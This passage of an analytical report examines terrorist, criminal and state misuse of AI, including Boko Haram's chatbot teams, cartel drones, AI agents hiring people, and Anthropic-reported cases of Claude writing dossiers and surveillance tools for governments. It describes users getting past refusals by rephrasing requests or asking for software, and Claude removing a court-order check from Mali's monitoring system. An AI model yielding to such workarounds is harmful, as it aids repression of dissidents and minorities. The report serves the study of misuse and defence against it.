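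Several suspects never carried out an attack. French police arrested a 17-year-old who had asked ChatGPT about explosives, according to the OECD's *French Teen Used ChatGPT to Plan Terrorist Attacks* (2025). In August 2026, Canadian police arrested a Montreal teenager whom they suspected of planning a school attack with the help of AI. The police have not disclosed what the teenager asked, so nobody outside the investigation can compare any help the AI gave with what a web search would have provided.

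*“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026), by ICCT, a research centre in The Hague, counts at least eleven AI-assisted plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. Broekaert and Webber's *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (2025) also found a marked increase. Part of the increase was to be expected, because far more people were using chatbots for everything. Drawing on that survey, Kempkey and colleagues found limited evidence that AI had made the attacks more successful than older methods would have.

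Attack totals can't show whether AI has led to more attacks. ASIS International reports that attacks in the EU fell from 58 in 2024 to 45 in 2025, but with totals this small, chance alone could produce a fall of that size. Chance could also hide a 20% rise caused by AI, which would be only about ten attacks a year.

### Boko Haram's AI teams

The best evidence that AI can stand in for an experienced adviser comes from Boko Haram's war. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of the group for a study published in July 2026. According to a summary of the study in HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, both main factions had used chatbots to help with weapons, plan attacks and review what had gone wrong afterwards.

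Each faction had set up teams of five to 20 people to ask the models questions and pass the answers to commanders. Most ordinary fighters were not allowed to use the tools. Foreign operatives linked to Islamic State had trained selected commanders in person between 2023 and 2025, teaching 30 to 50 people at one session. They had also supplied laptops and paid subscriptions.

A former Boko Haram fighter explained AI's appeal to Juelich, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026): "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." But fighters still needed dangerous practice when they used AI to help them learn motorcycle jumps from a film, so that they could clear the trenches around army bases. The Decoder reports that 18 of them died in training, while eight made the jump.

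Other interviewees said they had learned from AI to send smaller, better coordinated units, and that it had made their explosives more powerful. ASIS International treats these accounts as a sign of uplift. But the study didn't measure how much AI had improved the group's abilities or claim that any attack would have been impossible without AI. The same trainers and contacts could also teach other skills, so former members may credit AI with gains that came partly from people.

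The interviews are stronger evidence about how widely an organised group can adopt AI. *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) had looked at publicly known cases and found that adoption was relatively slow and mostly experimental. Researchers had previously relied on what groups left on forums and messaging channels, where propaganda is much easier to see than battlefield advice. Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, said the interviews supported what his own research had begun to find, according to France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026).

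### Propaganda in more languages

Terrorist groups have adopted new communication tools faster than new weapons, because an attack achieves little for them if nobody hears about it. Islamic State's Afghan branch has reportedly trained its propagandists to use AI since 2023. After an attack in Bamiyan, Afghanistan, in May 2024, supporters released a news bulletin read by an artificial presenter. The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025) describes three years of research by MEMRI, an American organisation that monitors Middle Eastern media. MEMRI found groups experimenting with AI to make posters, music videos and audio versions of existing texts.

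AI removes the need for many of the translators, narrators and designers who used to produce recruitment material. An artificial presenter also can't be identified and arrested. A small group can write one version of a message for people angry about a war and another for people who feel humiliated or alone, much as advertisers do.

Producing more propaganda doesn't guarantee a larger audience. Terrorist groups compete for attention with everyone else who uses the same tools, and platforms remove much of what these groups post. Most people who see extremist material reject it. If one viewer in a million planned an attack, a campaign would need to reach another ten million people to produce ten more planners, and the additional viewers might be less receptive than the first.

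False reports may need fewer believers to cause harm. In the hours after an attack, when nobody knows how many attackers there were, a fabricated video of an atrocity could provoke riots or revenge before anyone disproves it. CSIS considers such moments especially dangerous.

### Talking to potential recruits

A human recruiter can hold only a limited number of conversations, but a chatbot could answer questions and validate grievances for thousands of people at once, as the dating studio's AI personas did with paying customers. CSIS thinks these conversations may be AI's most socially significant effect on terrorism.

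Writers most often cite the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who went to Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had told a chatbot "girlfriend" about his plan, and it had replied approvingly. The chatbot may have strengthened his resolve, but it did not give him the idea, since he had already applied for jobs that would bring him close to the royal family. The judge also found that he had become psychotic.

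Jonathan Hall, the British government's independent reviewer of terrorism laws, has warned of chatbots that recruit for terrorist causes. An article for GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, questions the evidence behind the warning. The French teenager and his lawyer said that ChatGPT had influenced his radicalisation. Their account is more direct evidence, but a suspect has reason to shift some of the blame.

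Besides persuading recruits, a group organising a plot has to check that they are competent and are not undercover officers. Recruits also have to worry that a stranger online is an officer, and they will have more reason to worry once the police can run convincing chatbots too. AI therefore seems more likely to encourage people who act alone than to help a secret organisation gain members.

### More attacks or deadlier ones

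In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey and colleagues rate how likely AI-assisted planning is to increase each of the three factors in their formula for expected harm. They focus on catastrophic terrorism and use British intelligence analysts' probability scale, in which "unlikely" means about 25–35%, a "realistic possibility" 40–50% and "likely" 55–75%.

| | In the near term | With more capable AI agents |
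|---|---|---|
| More attempts | Realistic possibility | Likely |
| A higher success rate | Realistic possibility | Likely |
| More severe attacks | Unlikely | Realistic possibility |

They expect more attempts because AI could guide people who lack training or an organisation, and they expect more of those attempts to succeed because plans would improve. AI agents that could handle purchasing and reconnaissance might eventually ease some of the physical obstacles that limit the severity of attacks, but such systems are least developed in delivery.

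These ratings were made with moderate confidence and describe only the direction of change. They would fit a 5% rise in both attempts and the success rate, which would produce about 10% more successful attacks, or a doubling of both, which would produce four times as many.

The success rate could also fall while the number of successful attacks rises. Suppose 20 of 100 attempts succeed in a year. If AI leads to 50 more attempts by less capable people, and five of those succeed, the success rate drops from 20% to 17%, but the number of successful attacks rises from 20 to 25.

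The paper expresses low confidence that AI will help separate groups work together. Iran spent four decades building its network of allied armed groups, and AI can't quickly supply the trust such alliances depend on. According to the paper, fighters had so far carried ordinary skills out of war zones, but not knowledge of AI. But the Boko Haram interviews, published a month earlier, suggest that knowledge of AI was already spreading by the same routes.

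CSIS argues that terrorist groups have historically been capable adopters of existing methods rather than pioneers of new ones. Even the attacks of 11 September 2001 combined two established methods, hijacking and suicide attack. CSIS therefore expects AI to make lower-level actors only modestly more competent, but warns that small improvements matter when a capable group already attacks often.

Both views expect AI to help weak planners more than it expands what terrorists can destroy. Terrorists who are cautious about new weapons may still use chatbots. Broekaert and Clarke describe a theory by the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin that violent extremists choose technology that is cheap, simple and easy to buy. Chatbots meet all three criteria. Terrorists could use AI constantly and still carry out the same kinds of attack as before.

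### Chat records and refusals

An attacker who consults a chatbot instead of a human adviser has one fewer person who might inform on them, but the conversation can leave a written record of the plan. Such records helped investigators reconstruct the Las Vegas and Palm Springs attacks afterwards. To prevent an attack, someone has to recognise the danger in time and tell the police.

Months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI banned an account belonging to the attacker for breaking its rules on violent content. It did not alert the police, because it judged that the activity fell short of an imminent threat, according to The Daily Wire's *The Next Radical Shooter May Have An AI Assistant*. The company later found that the attacker had a second account. Whether an alert would have prevented the killings is unknown.

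Reporting more users would catch more plotters, but it would also mean reporting many more innocent people. If a service had 500 million users, 50 of whom were planning an attack, a system that detected 90% of the planners and wrongly flagged 0.01% of everyone else would report 45 planners and about 50,000 innocent people, including novelists and people in distress. The company could have staff read the conversations to narrow the list, but this would expose the private thoughts of many people who had done nothing wrong.

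Refusals may deter some planners, especially if they make a nervous amateur worry about being watched. The effect is hard to measure because people who give up rarely come to anyone's attention. Boko Haram's trained users regarded refusals as manageable and switched accounts or asked their foreign trainers for help. A teenager acting alone has no trainers to ask, so the same safeguards probably work better against isolated amateurs than against organised groups. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no record with a developer, so the police would have to find the computer itself.

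## Weapons, transport and people on the ground

A chatbot can improve an attacker's plan in minutes, but somebody still has to buy the parts, move them, assemble them and use the weapon. Software helps least with this physical work. A hacker can rerun a failed program at once, while a failed bomb or rocket uses up materials and may alert the police. The time AI saves is also often small. If planning and paperwork take 20% of the hours in a plot, an AI system that did them instantly would cut the total time by at most 20%.

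A group of weapons engineers in northern Yemen, GTG-87001, ran into this limit. According to Anthropic, they wrote guidance software for a rocket using several copies of Claude in place of human software engineers. They test-fired a rocket, but the test apparently failed, and within hours they went back to Claude to find out why. They could simulate as many flights as they liked, but each real test needed another rocket. All four groups that Anthropic caught developing weapons software already had access to the hardware and knew how to work with it.

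AI could still weaken the limit by making purchases, steering weapons, hiring people for the physical work, or controlling robots that do it.

### Buying under a false description

Many weapon parts also have civilian uses, so governments control their export instead of banning it. Sellers usually need a licence to export a controlled product and must say who will use it and for what. To get around these rules, excluded buyers use other companies and false descriptions, which takes a lot of searching and correspondence.

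GTG-27006 was a self-described procurement manager at a design bureau in Moscow who used Claude to find suppliers and intermediaries abroad, write enquiries in three languages and draft tender documents. In the emails, the manager presented the buyer as an unnamed research organisation, although the goods were probably for the Russian government and defence industry. The manager also used Claude to help write briefings for a director, and in them openly described the scheme as a way around European trade controls.

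Claude also did much of the office work. Together with software that operated a web browser, it collected prices and links for about 40 items per tender and merged the spreadsheets. Anthropic says this completely automated a job that would have taken a clerk a lot of manual work.

None of the requests looked unusual, because honest companies also ask for quotes and fill in tender forms. That makes this kind of misuse hard for a developer to catch, and also for suppliers, since each supplier sees only its own part of the correspondence.

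But Claude couldn't make a supplier sell, or get a parcel through customs. Anthropic describes what the manager was trying to obtain, including one order that had supposedly already shipped, but doesn't say how much of it arrived.

Using AI to send many disguised enquiries helps buyers most when a product has many suppliers. If one enquiry in 20 leads to a sale, a clerk who writes to 20 suppliers gets one sale, and an AI system that writes to 400 gets 20. A specialised sensor may have only five makers, and writing to each of them 80 times would mainly arouse suspicion. Export controls should therefore remain most effective for products with few makers, especially if those makers tell one another who has been asking.

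### Armed drones in Mexico and Colombia

Drones have already made it easier to deliver weapons. A gang can buy a drone online and use it to attack a rival or a police station without sending anyone nearby.

Kempkey and colleagues cite figures from CSIS's *Illicit Innovation* that show drone attacks by Mexican cartels rising from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023. The Latin Times reports a much lower count. For Colombia, The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026) gives figures from the defence ministry and ACLED, an organisation that records armed conflict.

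| Drone attacks | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, CSIS | 5 | 107 | 233 | 260 (half year) | – | – |
| Mexico, The Latin Times | – | – | – | 35 | 77 | – |
| Colombia, ACLED | – | – | – | 1 | 38 | 149 |
| Colombia, defence ministry | – | – | – | 0 | 61 | 333 |

Longer-term totals for Mexico also differ. NCITE (2026), an American research centre on terrorism, analysed public reports of armed drone incidents from 2021 to 2025, counting only cartels that the United States lists as terrorist organisations. DroneXL (2026) gives the total as 221, which is less than the other series shows for 2022 alone. *Más de mil ataques con drones en México* (2026), from the Mexican weekly Zeta, combines military records with other sources and reports more than a thousand attacks since 2020. Every series in the table rises, so attacks have probably increased, though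 nobody knows by how much.

Armed-drone use in Latin America has continued to grow. ACLED has recorded about 670 armed-drone events there since 2018, more than 72% of them between January 2025 and late August 2026, according to Amaya's *Drones are becoming organized crime's weapon of choice in Latin America*.

General-purpose AI can't explain how this began, because the higher Mexican count had already reached 233 in 2022 and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year. Cheap commercial drones and human teachers are a better explanation. Mexican groups have sought out former Colombian soldiers for their expertise with explosives, according to Amaya. Ukrainian counterintelligence has investigated reports that people linked to cartels joined Ukraine's International Legion, a unit for foreign volunteers, to learn to fly attack drones. Kempkey and colleagues point out that the Mexican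 attacks were multiplying before those reports appeared.

Only 27 of the 221 cartel drone attacks were fatal. They killed 77 people, or about one for every three attacks overall. Human Rights Watch found that drone strikes by Haiti's security forces killed at least 1,243 people in 141 operations in less than eleven months, or almost nine per operation. The comparison is rough because an operation may involve several drones, but it suggests that cartels could become much deadlier without any new technology.

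### Software for a swarm

An attack drone normally needs a pilot, and pilots take time to train. Software that steered several drones at once would reduce the number of pilots needed. In May 2026 a small team that Anthropic calls GTG-27005, probably freelancers in Russia, began using Claude to write such software for drones that explode on their targets. The design allowed the drones to select targets, including people, and to detonate without human approval.

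The team used footage of combat in Ukraine to train software to tell enemy equipment from Russian equipment. It tested the system in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards. Anthropic doesn't report that a swarm ever flew. A simulator can leave out many problems that occur outdoors, such as bad weather, jammed radio signals or a camera that mistakes a tractor for a tank.

A project like this would normally need several kinds of engineer, so AI may have helped the team a great deal. But its members already did freelance technical work for a living and had ties to a university with a research centre. They also claimed to have funding from the Russian defence ministry and two other state programmes, but Anthropic could not verify this.

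Finished software would ease the shortage of pilots but not the shortage of weapons. If one person could direct ten drones, a gang with five pilots could launch 50 at once, but it would need 50 drones and 50 explosive charges. A rich cartel could probably afford them, but most lone attackers could not.

Criminals in Latin America still mostly use drones to drop explosives. The experts Amaya consulted knew of no case of organised crime there using drones that explode on impact. War on the Rocks does describe one such attack by a rebel group on a Colombian navy patrol boat, but it caused little damage.

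### Saboteurs recruited online

An organiser who can't be present can pay someone local to act. European governments expelled many Russian agents after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026) describes how Russia now outsources operations in Europe to amateurs, some of whom it finds on the messaging app Telegram. The organisers stay out of reach and lose little when a recruit goes to prison. UNITED24 Media's *By Day, He Taught Salsa in Russia* describes a dance teacher in Russia who recruited at least a dozen people in 2024 for sabotage in four EU countries.

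Russian acts of sabotage in Europe rose 16% in the year to September 2026, according to a paper by IISS, a defence research institute in London, cited in The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026). Germany and Poland remained the main targets. Richterova (2026), in *‘You Attacked the Home of a Very High-Ranking Individual in Britain’*, treats the arson attacks aimed at Keir Starmer, Britain's prime minister at the time, as part of Russia's sabotage campaign.

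The dance teacher's case shows that human recruiters can arrange this kind of sabotage without AI. AI could save them time, because a model that can court thousands of people on a dating app could also chat with thousands of possible saboteurs in their own languages. More recruits would not necessarily lead to more successful sabotage, because amateurs panic, take the money without doing the job, or tell the police what they know.

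The recruits take most of the risk. Euronews' *Ukrainian national convicted by German court over links to Russian sabotage plot* (2026) reports that a German court convicted a man in August 2026 over a Russian-linked plot. Russia also punishes sabotage on its own territory. The Insider's *Number of sabotage convictions in Russia up more than 100-fold* (2026) compares recent convictions with those before the invasion, although part of the increase may come from prosecutors using the charge more readily. Two defendants in Russia got nine years each for setting fire to a relay cabinet. A small payment doesn't make up for the risk of a sentence like that, so recruiters depend on people who are desperate or don't understand the risk.

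### AI agents that hire people

An AI agent can hire people through ordinary freelance websites if its user gives it an account and a way to pay (Krook, 2026, *The AI Criminal Mastermind*). A newer website, RentAHuman, exists specifically for AI agents to hire people. One agent used it to ask for someone to bring its user a cold Pepsi outside a Barcelona club.

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined all 303 tasks publicly visible on the site on 20 February 2026. At least 99 had come through channels meant for software, though a person may have been behind some of these. The median payment was $25 per worker. The researchers classified the tasks independently and found six kinds of abuse, none of them violent, including fraudulent accounts, impersonation and reconnaissance.

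Workers saw a description of the task but not its purpose. They also couldn't tell who was hiring them, because the site labelled the poster as human in all 99 cases.

In early 2026, the site was a poor way to get anything done, legal or not. Its tasks drew 50,953 applications, but requesters had filled only about 2% of the 12,049 places on offer, and 35 of the 37 tasks marked as completed listed no worker. One of the researchers applied for a task to follow an Instagram page, followed it, and never received a reply or any money.

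Seven simple screening rules would have flagged 52 of the tasks, with one false alarm. The researchers wrote the rules after classifying the same tasks, so the rules would probably do worse on new tasks. The problem is older than AI agents. Earlier research that Mehta and Deshkumar cite found that about 30% of the jobs on the website Freelancer.com involved abuse.

### Splitting a plot into errands

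Krook argues that an AI agent could give each worker one part of a crime, so that no worker understood the whole. A person who unknowingly carries out someone else's crime is usually not guilty of it, and lawyers call such a person an innocent agent.

Human organisers have already done something similar. In 2017 two women smeared poison on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport, and he died soon afterwards. Both said they had thought it was a prank for a video. Prosecutors dropped the murder charge against one, and the other pleaded guilty to a lesser offence. The deception worked, but it required a team of North Korean agents, who had rehearsed with the women and supplied the poison.

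An AI agent working through strangers would have no such team. Each extra worker, like each extra accomplice, also adds a chance for something to go wrong. If six errands each have a 10% chance of failing or making the worker suspicious, splitting them into twelve smaller ones makes the whole plan more likely to succeed only if the risk of each falls to about 5% or less.

Some steps are hard to disguise, however small they are. A courier may not wonder what is in a sealed parcel, but someone who assembles a weapon will usually recognise it, and someone who sets fire to a house knows that it is a crime even without knowing who lives there. Krook's argument is about what could happen, and the abuse that Mehta and Deshkumar found consisted of separate tasks, not parts of a larger plot.

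A hiring website could look for such plots by comparing all the tasks that one account posts, since checking each task separately will miss an errand that looks innocent. An AI agent could respond by spreading its errands over several websites, which would then have to share information to detect the plot.

Krook wants to make both users and workers liable without proof of intent when a risk is common knowledge. For misuse, the gap in the law is narrower than this suggests, because a user who tells an agent to commit a crime already has the necessary intent. The difficulty is finding that user. Strict liability would make workers more careful, but it could punish people the agent had deceived.

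### Robots instead of hired hands

Unlike a human accomplice, a robot won't back out or talk to the police, and some models now cost no more than a car. In 2025 the Chinese company Unitree announced a small humanoid robot, the R1, for about $5,900. That autumn the California-based company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a household robot, at $20,000.

The R1 could run and turn cartwheels, but the basic version had no working fingers. 1X built NEO for chores such as tidying and fetching things, and planned for remote human operators to guide it through tasks it had not yet learned. A criminal who controlled a robot this way would be safer than an accomplice at the scene, but would save no labour.

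Hired people are also much cheaper than the robot. At the median payment on RentAHuman, the robot's $20,000 price would pay for 800 errands, and a price 90% lower would still pay for 80. A person can also drive a car, climb a fence and explain to a guard why they are there.

Robots work best where everything has a fixed place, as in an automated laboratory. An attacker usually has to work somewhere unfamiliar, with locked doors and people who would notice a humanoid robot carrying a package. If the robot depends on its maker for software, the maker may be able to see what it has done and switch it off. Drones avoid many of these problems because they fly over obstacles and don't have to handle anything delicate, which helps to explain why criminals already use them.

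### Traces and controls

Physical action leaves traces that a language model can't delete, including purchase records, camera footage and fingerprints. In August 2026 an attempted drone attack on a Ukrainian transport plane failed at Leipzig/Halle airport in Germany. By early September investigators had identified two suspects and were looking for at least four, but they doubted they would arrest any of them, according to YAC News' *Germany attacked by Russian saboteurs, Russia consulate shuts down* (2026). The risk of leaving traces deters people whom the police can still reach afterwards, but it does much less to deter a foreign government.

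Drones are hard to regulate because so many people have good reasons to own one. Brookings' *Democratizing harm*, an older study of armed groups and AI, judged outright bans unenforceable and recommended building restrictions into the software of commercial drones, such as blocks on flying near airports. Such restrictions last only as long as the maker supports them. In January 2025 DJI, the world's largest drone maker, stopped blocking flights over restricted areas in the United States and began warning pilots instead. Built-in restrictions also don't stop groups that write their own flight software, as GTG-27005 did.

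Governments are therefore spending more on stopping drones in the air. Mexico has placed 165 anti-drone systems along its northern border, Amaya reports. In January 2026 Colombia announced a $1.68 billion programme, according to Diálogo Américas' *Drones*. That is about $5 million for every attack its defence ministry counted in 2025, though the equipment should last for years. Defenders have to protect every likely target because attackers can choose where to strike.

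Controls on explosives may achieve more. European Union rules restrict public sales of chemicals that can be used to make bombs, and sellers must report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. Mexican cartels, however, have plenty of explosives. ABC News' *Why Mexican cartels are increasingly using car bombs and other explosives* (2026) reports that the army seized about 2,800 explosive devices nationwide in the four and a half years to 2023. In 2024 the authorities disarmed nearly 3,200 in Michoacán alone. The Rio Times' *Mexico Seizes 48 Drones in Sinaloa Cartel Heartland* (2026) reports that troops who seized 48 drones in Sinaloa in October 2026 also found 36 homemade bombs and six landmines.

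Europeans can buy much the same drones as Mexicans, so the supply of explosives greatly affects what a criminal can do with a drone. Better steering software would be most dangerous if used by groups that already have explosives, such as Mexican cartels, or that can get them from a government.

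## States that need fewer analysts, officials and soldiers

Governments have the money, weapons and experts that most criminals and terrorists lack, but are more often short of people to read the information they collect, understand the languages it is in and carry out orders. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, or one for every 180 inhabitants, and about twice as many informants.

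Phones and cameras have made information much easier to collect, but people read no faster than they did in 1989. In a country with 25 million phone lines, reviewing each line for one minute a day would take about 52,000 analysts working eight-hour shifts. Security services therefore look closely only at people they already suspect. A general-purpose model could read the information collected on everyone else, in almost any major language, without the risk of an employee resigning or defecting.

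AI also helps state hackers and scientists, but most of them are experts whom governments already employ. AI could change repression more, because much of that work is routine.

### Dossiers on religious leaders

In September 2026, Anthropic described a Chinese intelligence operation, which it calls GTG-14020, that used Claude to write dossiers on religious figures. The subjects included Catholic cardinals across Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhists and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Claude read sources in several languages and filled in Chinese templates for recording each person's activities connected with China, any scandals, and a "grab handle", meaning something the state could use to pressure them.

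Claude did the work of translators and analysts. According to Anthropic, the unit once had many teams of analysts, and a single office now produces thousands of investigations a month. If each investigation took an analyst one working day, 3,000 a month would require about 140 analysts.

The company doesn't explain how it knows the unit's former size, and its detailed account of the case describes one person running four lines of work. It is also unclear how thorough an "investigation" was, since a template filled in from public sources might count as one. The link to the Chinese state is an inference from the choice of targets, the official vocabulary in the documents, and one user's statement that they were an information security officer for the state. Anthropic reports no refusals in this case.

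### One consultant and 25 million SIM cards

In Mali, a single subscriber, GTG-50027, used Claude instead of human engineers for most of the engineering work on Lakana 360, a system that monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. The system collects call records, text messages and voice calls, recognises people by voice when they change SIM cards, and flags those who use encryption. An intelligence officer can enter any phone number and get a dossier written by a language model.

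Malian law requires a court order before certain records can be disclosed. At the subscriber's request, Claude removed that requirement from the part of the system that writes dossiers. A phone company clerk handling a request for records can ask to see the order, but with this system an officer could get the dossier without anyone asking for one.

Anthropic reports no refusals in this case either. Its ban on the account did not stop the surveillance, because the dossiers came from a model on the agency's own computers and the finished system doesn't need Claude. The company infers that the subscriber was probably an independent consultant in Bamako, the capital, working with the state intelligence service. It cites reports that Malian security services have abducted journalists and opposition figures, but doesn't link any abduction to Lakana 360.

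A criminal with the same software would have had little to monitor, because the system depends on access to the phone networks, which a government can demand.

### Recruiting informants without speaking Arabic

The operator of GTG-14010 worked in Chinese and knew no Arabic, but used Claude to try to recruit informants in Syria. The operator wanted information about armed Uyghur units that had joined the new Syrian army. Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang in western China, and China regards these units as terrorists.

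Claude first sorted messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels to find people who were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned. The operator then contacted some of these people and offered to pay for information. Over several days Claude drafted messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they arrived and advised on what to write next. It also checked the messages for mistakes while playing the role of an Arabic-speaking expert. Claude did the work of a translator and a regional specialist, and some of the work of an officer who handles informants.

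The same model wrote and checked the messages, so the operator could not have noticed an error that the model missed both times.

Claude refused several of the most serious requests, including help with covert interrogation and with creating many fake personas. Anthropic assesses with low confidence that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security, and only suspects that the results went to an intelligence officer. It doesn't say whether anyone agreed to become an informant. The operator also looked for people with relatives in Xinjiang. Only someone working with the police there could threaten those relatives, so this part of the plan depended on power the state already had.

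### Getting past refusals

In another Chinese case, Claude refused to produce a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest. After the user rephrased the request, Claude wrote guidance naming ten private citizens as targets for "control". The measures included intercepting people who planned to petition the authorities and summoning others for questioning. In a related operation, a local state security bureau used Claude for daily briefings on dissidents abroad and turned its method into a manual for the rest of the office.

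Two Iranian units got around Claude's refusals by asking for software. Claude turned down explicit requests to profile people but wrote many of the tools the units used for profiling. One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year. It also used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and pick out 39 opposition accounts. At ten seconds per tweet, a person would have needed almost 11 working weeks to read them.

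Some of the other automation was modest. A contractor who probably worked for Chinese government clients had Claude process 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day. AI may have made this work cheaper or more regular, but one or two people could have read that many articles without it.

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that AI was making surveillance cheaper but not changing whom governments target, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). The cases fit this, since most targets belonged to groups that China and Iran have long persecuted. But lower costs can still let governments watch more members of those groups, including people once too obscure to be worth an analyst's time.

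Once AI reads the surveillance material, the number of police may become the main limit. If a model wrongly labelled 1% of a population of ten million as hostile, it would flag 100,000 people. A thousand officers who each questioned two people a day would need 50 days to question them all. A repressive government can tolerate such errors more easily than a thief, who loses money on them, because most of the harm can fall on innocent people.

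### Does AI surveillance reduce protest?

The best-known evidence comes from facial recognition in China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared 9,267 incidents of local unrest from 2014 to 2020 with nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China’s authoritarian regime stay in control*. After unrest, local governments bought more facial-recognition AI, and these purchases reduced later unrest.

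The purchases also encouraged the companies that sold the technology to innovate. MIT News' *How AI-tocracy emerges* describes a cycle in which AI helps keep the government in power and the government's spending improves the AI.

The incidents come from a database built from news reports, so a city that censored its press more tightly after unrest would appear calmer than it was. The study also ended before general-purpose models came into wide use. Language models can search private messages for people who are planning to protest, whereas facial recognition identifies people once they are on the street.

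Cameras can't always prevent a sudden mass protest. In November 2022, after a deadly fire in Urumqi, people in many Chinese cities demonstrated against Covid restrictions. Police later tracked some of them down, partly through phone data. Surveillance probably deters people most when they expect few others to join them, because the police can then punish everyone who protests.

### Propaganda that few people see

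Governments also use AI to shape opinion, but most of the influence operations Anthropic found reached few real people. The company described nine operations and rated the reach of eight on a scale from 1 (a single community on one platform) to 6. The scores were 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4.

A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for paying clients. Most drew little visible response. The operation that scored four was a Russian one in the Central African Republic, where a radio station broadcast the material every day. The station already had listeners, and AI only supplied more material to broadcast.

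These ratings may understate what such operations can achieve, because Anthropic stopped several before they built an audience. The ratings also measure reach, not whether the operations changed anyone's mind.

Personal conversations may work better than fake news sites. People linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group had Claude study about 8,400 posts by a real activist and then chat with the activist's contacts in the same style. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The impersonators didn't have to build an audience because they used the activist's existing relationships.

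### North Korea's remote workers

North Korea uses AI in a scheme that places computer specialists in remote jobs with foreign companies under false identities. The government takes most of their wages, which are a steadier source of income than thefts such as the one from Bybit, though such thefts bring in more at once.

The workers need technical skills and must pass as Americans or Europeans. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes how they used Claude to invent careers, tailor applications and answer interview questions. Once hired, they used it to write code and understand their colleagues, and one asked what a co-worker meant by "our first picnic of the season". Programming made up about 90% of the activity and interview preparation the other 10%. About 80% of their use was consistent with already having a job.

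North Korea used to train these IT workers for years at elite universities, which limited how many it could deploy. Anthropic concluded that AI had effectively removed this limit, because the workers it observed seemed unable to write basic code or professional English without help. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because skilled people also ask simple questions about unfamiliar tools, and Anthropic may have caught mainly the weaker workers. A later warning from several governments, IC3's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), describes the workers as often highly skilled.

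The same alert reports that they increasingly rely on other people to open accounts, attend job interviews and meet employers in person. So AI has not removed the need for accomplices, and stricter checks by employers may have increased it.

Someone also has to receive the laptop that a new employer sends. Accomplices in the United States keep these laptops running in "laptop farms", often in ordinary homes, so that a worker abroad can log in and appear to be in the country. In October 2026 the US Justice Department (2026) announced charges against 14 people, operations at more than 40 suspected farms in Texas and the seizure of about 187 devices. Greig (2026) reports that two of the accused allegedly helped a group of North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies. That averages about $43,000 per company, less than a year's pay for most American programmers.

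Official estimates of the total are much higher, but they are hard to reconcile. The US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* (March 2026) puts the revenue at nearly $800 million in 2024 (the DPRK is North Korea). CSIS's *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker* gives a range of $350–800 million a year. *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of 11 governments, estimates $450–800 million for 2025, but this covers all North Korean labourers abroad, including factory workers.

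The number of known workers is hard to reconcile with the highest revenue estimates. MSMT's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) counts 1,000 to 1,500 computer specialists in China, by far the largest group abroad. They typically earn $3,500 to $10,000 a month, according to 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025). Even if all 1,500 earned $10,000 a month, they would bring in only $180 million a year. The rest would have to come from workers inside North Korea, from a few very high earners, or from theft and extortion.

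None of these figures isolates the effect of AI. Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions 10 People and One Entity* (2026) reports that the Treasury sanctioned ten more people and one organisation in October 2026 and listed AI tools among their networks' methods. AI could raise income without new recruits if it let each worker hold several jobs. Anthropic thinks this is likely but gives no count.

The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) reports that North Korea keeps its overseas labourers under strict control and takes 80–90% of their wages. If an AI model could do their jobs alone, the state would not need to guard workers or risk their defecting.

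### Why rulers need people to obey

Rulers depend on people who might refuse their orders. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. In December 2024 South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Some soldiers carried out their orders slowly or half-heartedly, and within hours lawmakers voted to lift martial law.

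Soldiers often do obey, as they did in Beijing in 1989, but a plotter can't be certain in advance that they will. Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders and each has a 95% chance of obeying. The chance that all 20 obey is only 36%. If machines replaced 15 of them, the chance that the remaining five all obeyed would be 77%.

That calculation treats each decision as independent, but soldiers watch one another and tend to join the side they expect to win, so one early refusal can spread. For the same reason, a few units of obedient machines could persuade wavering soldiers that resistance was hopeless.

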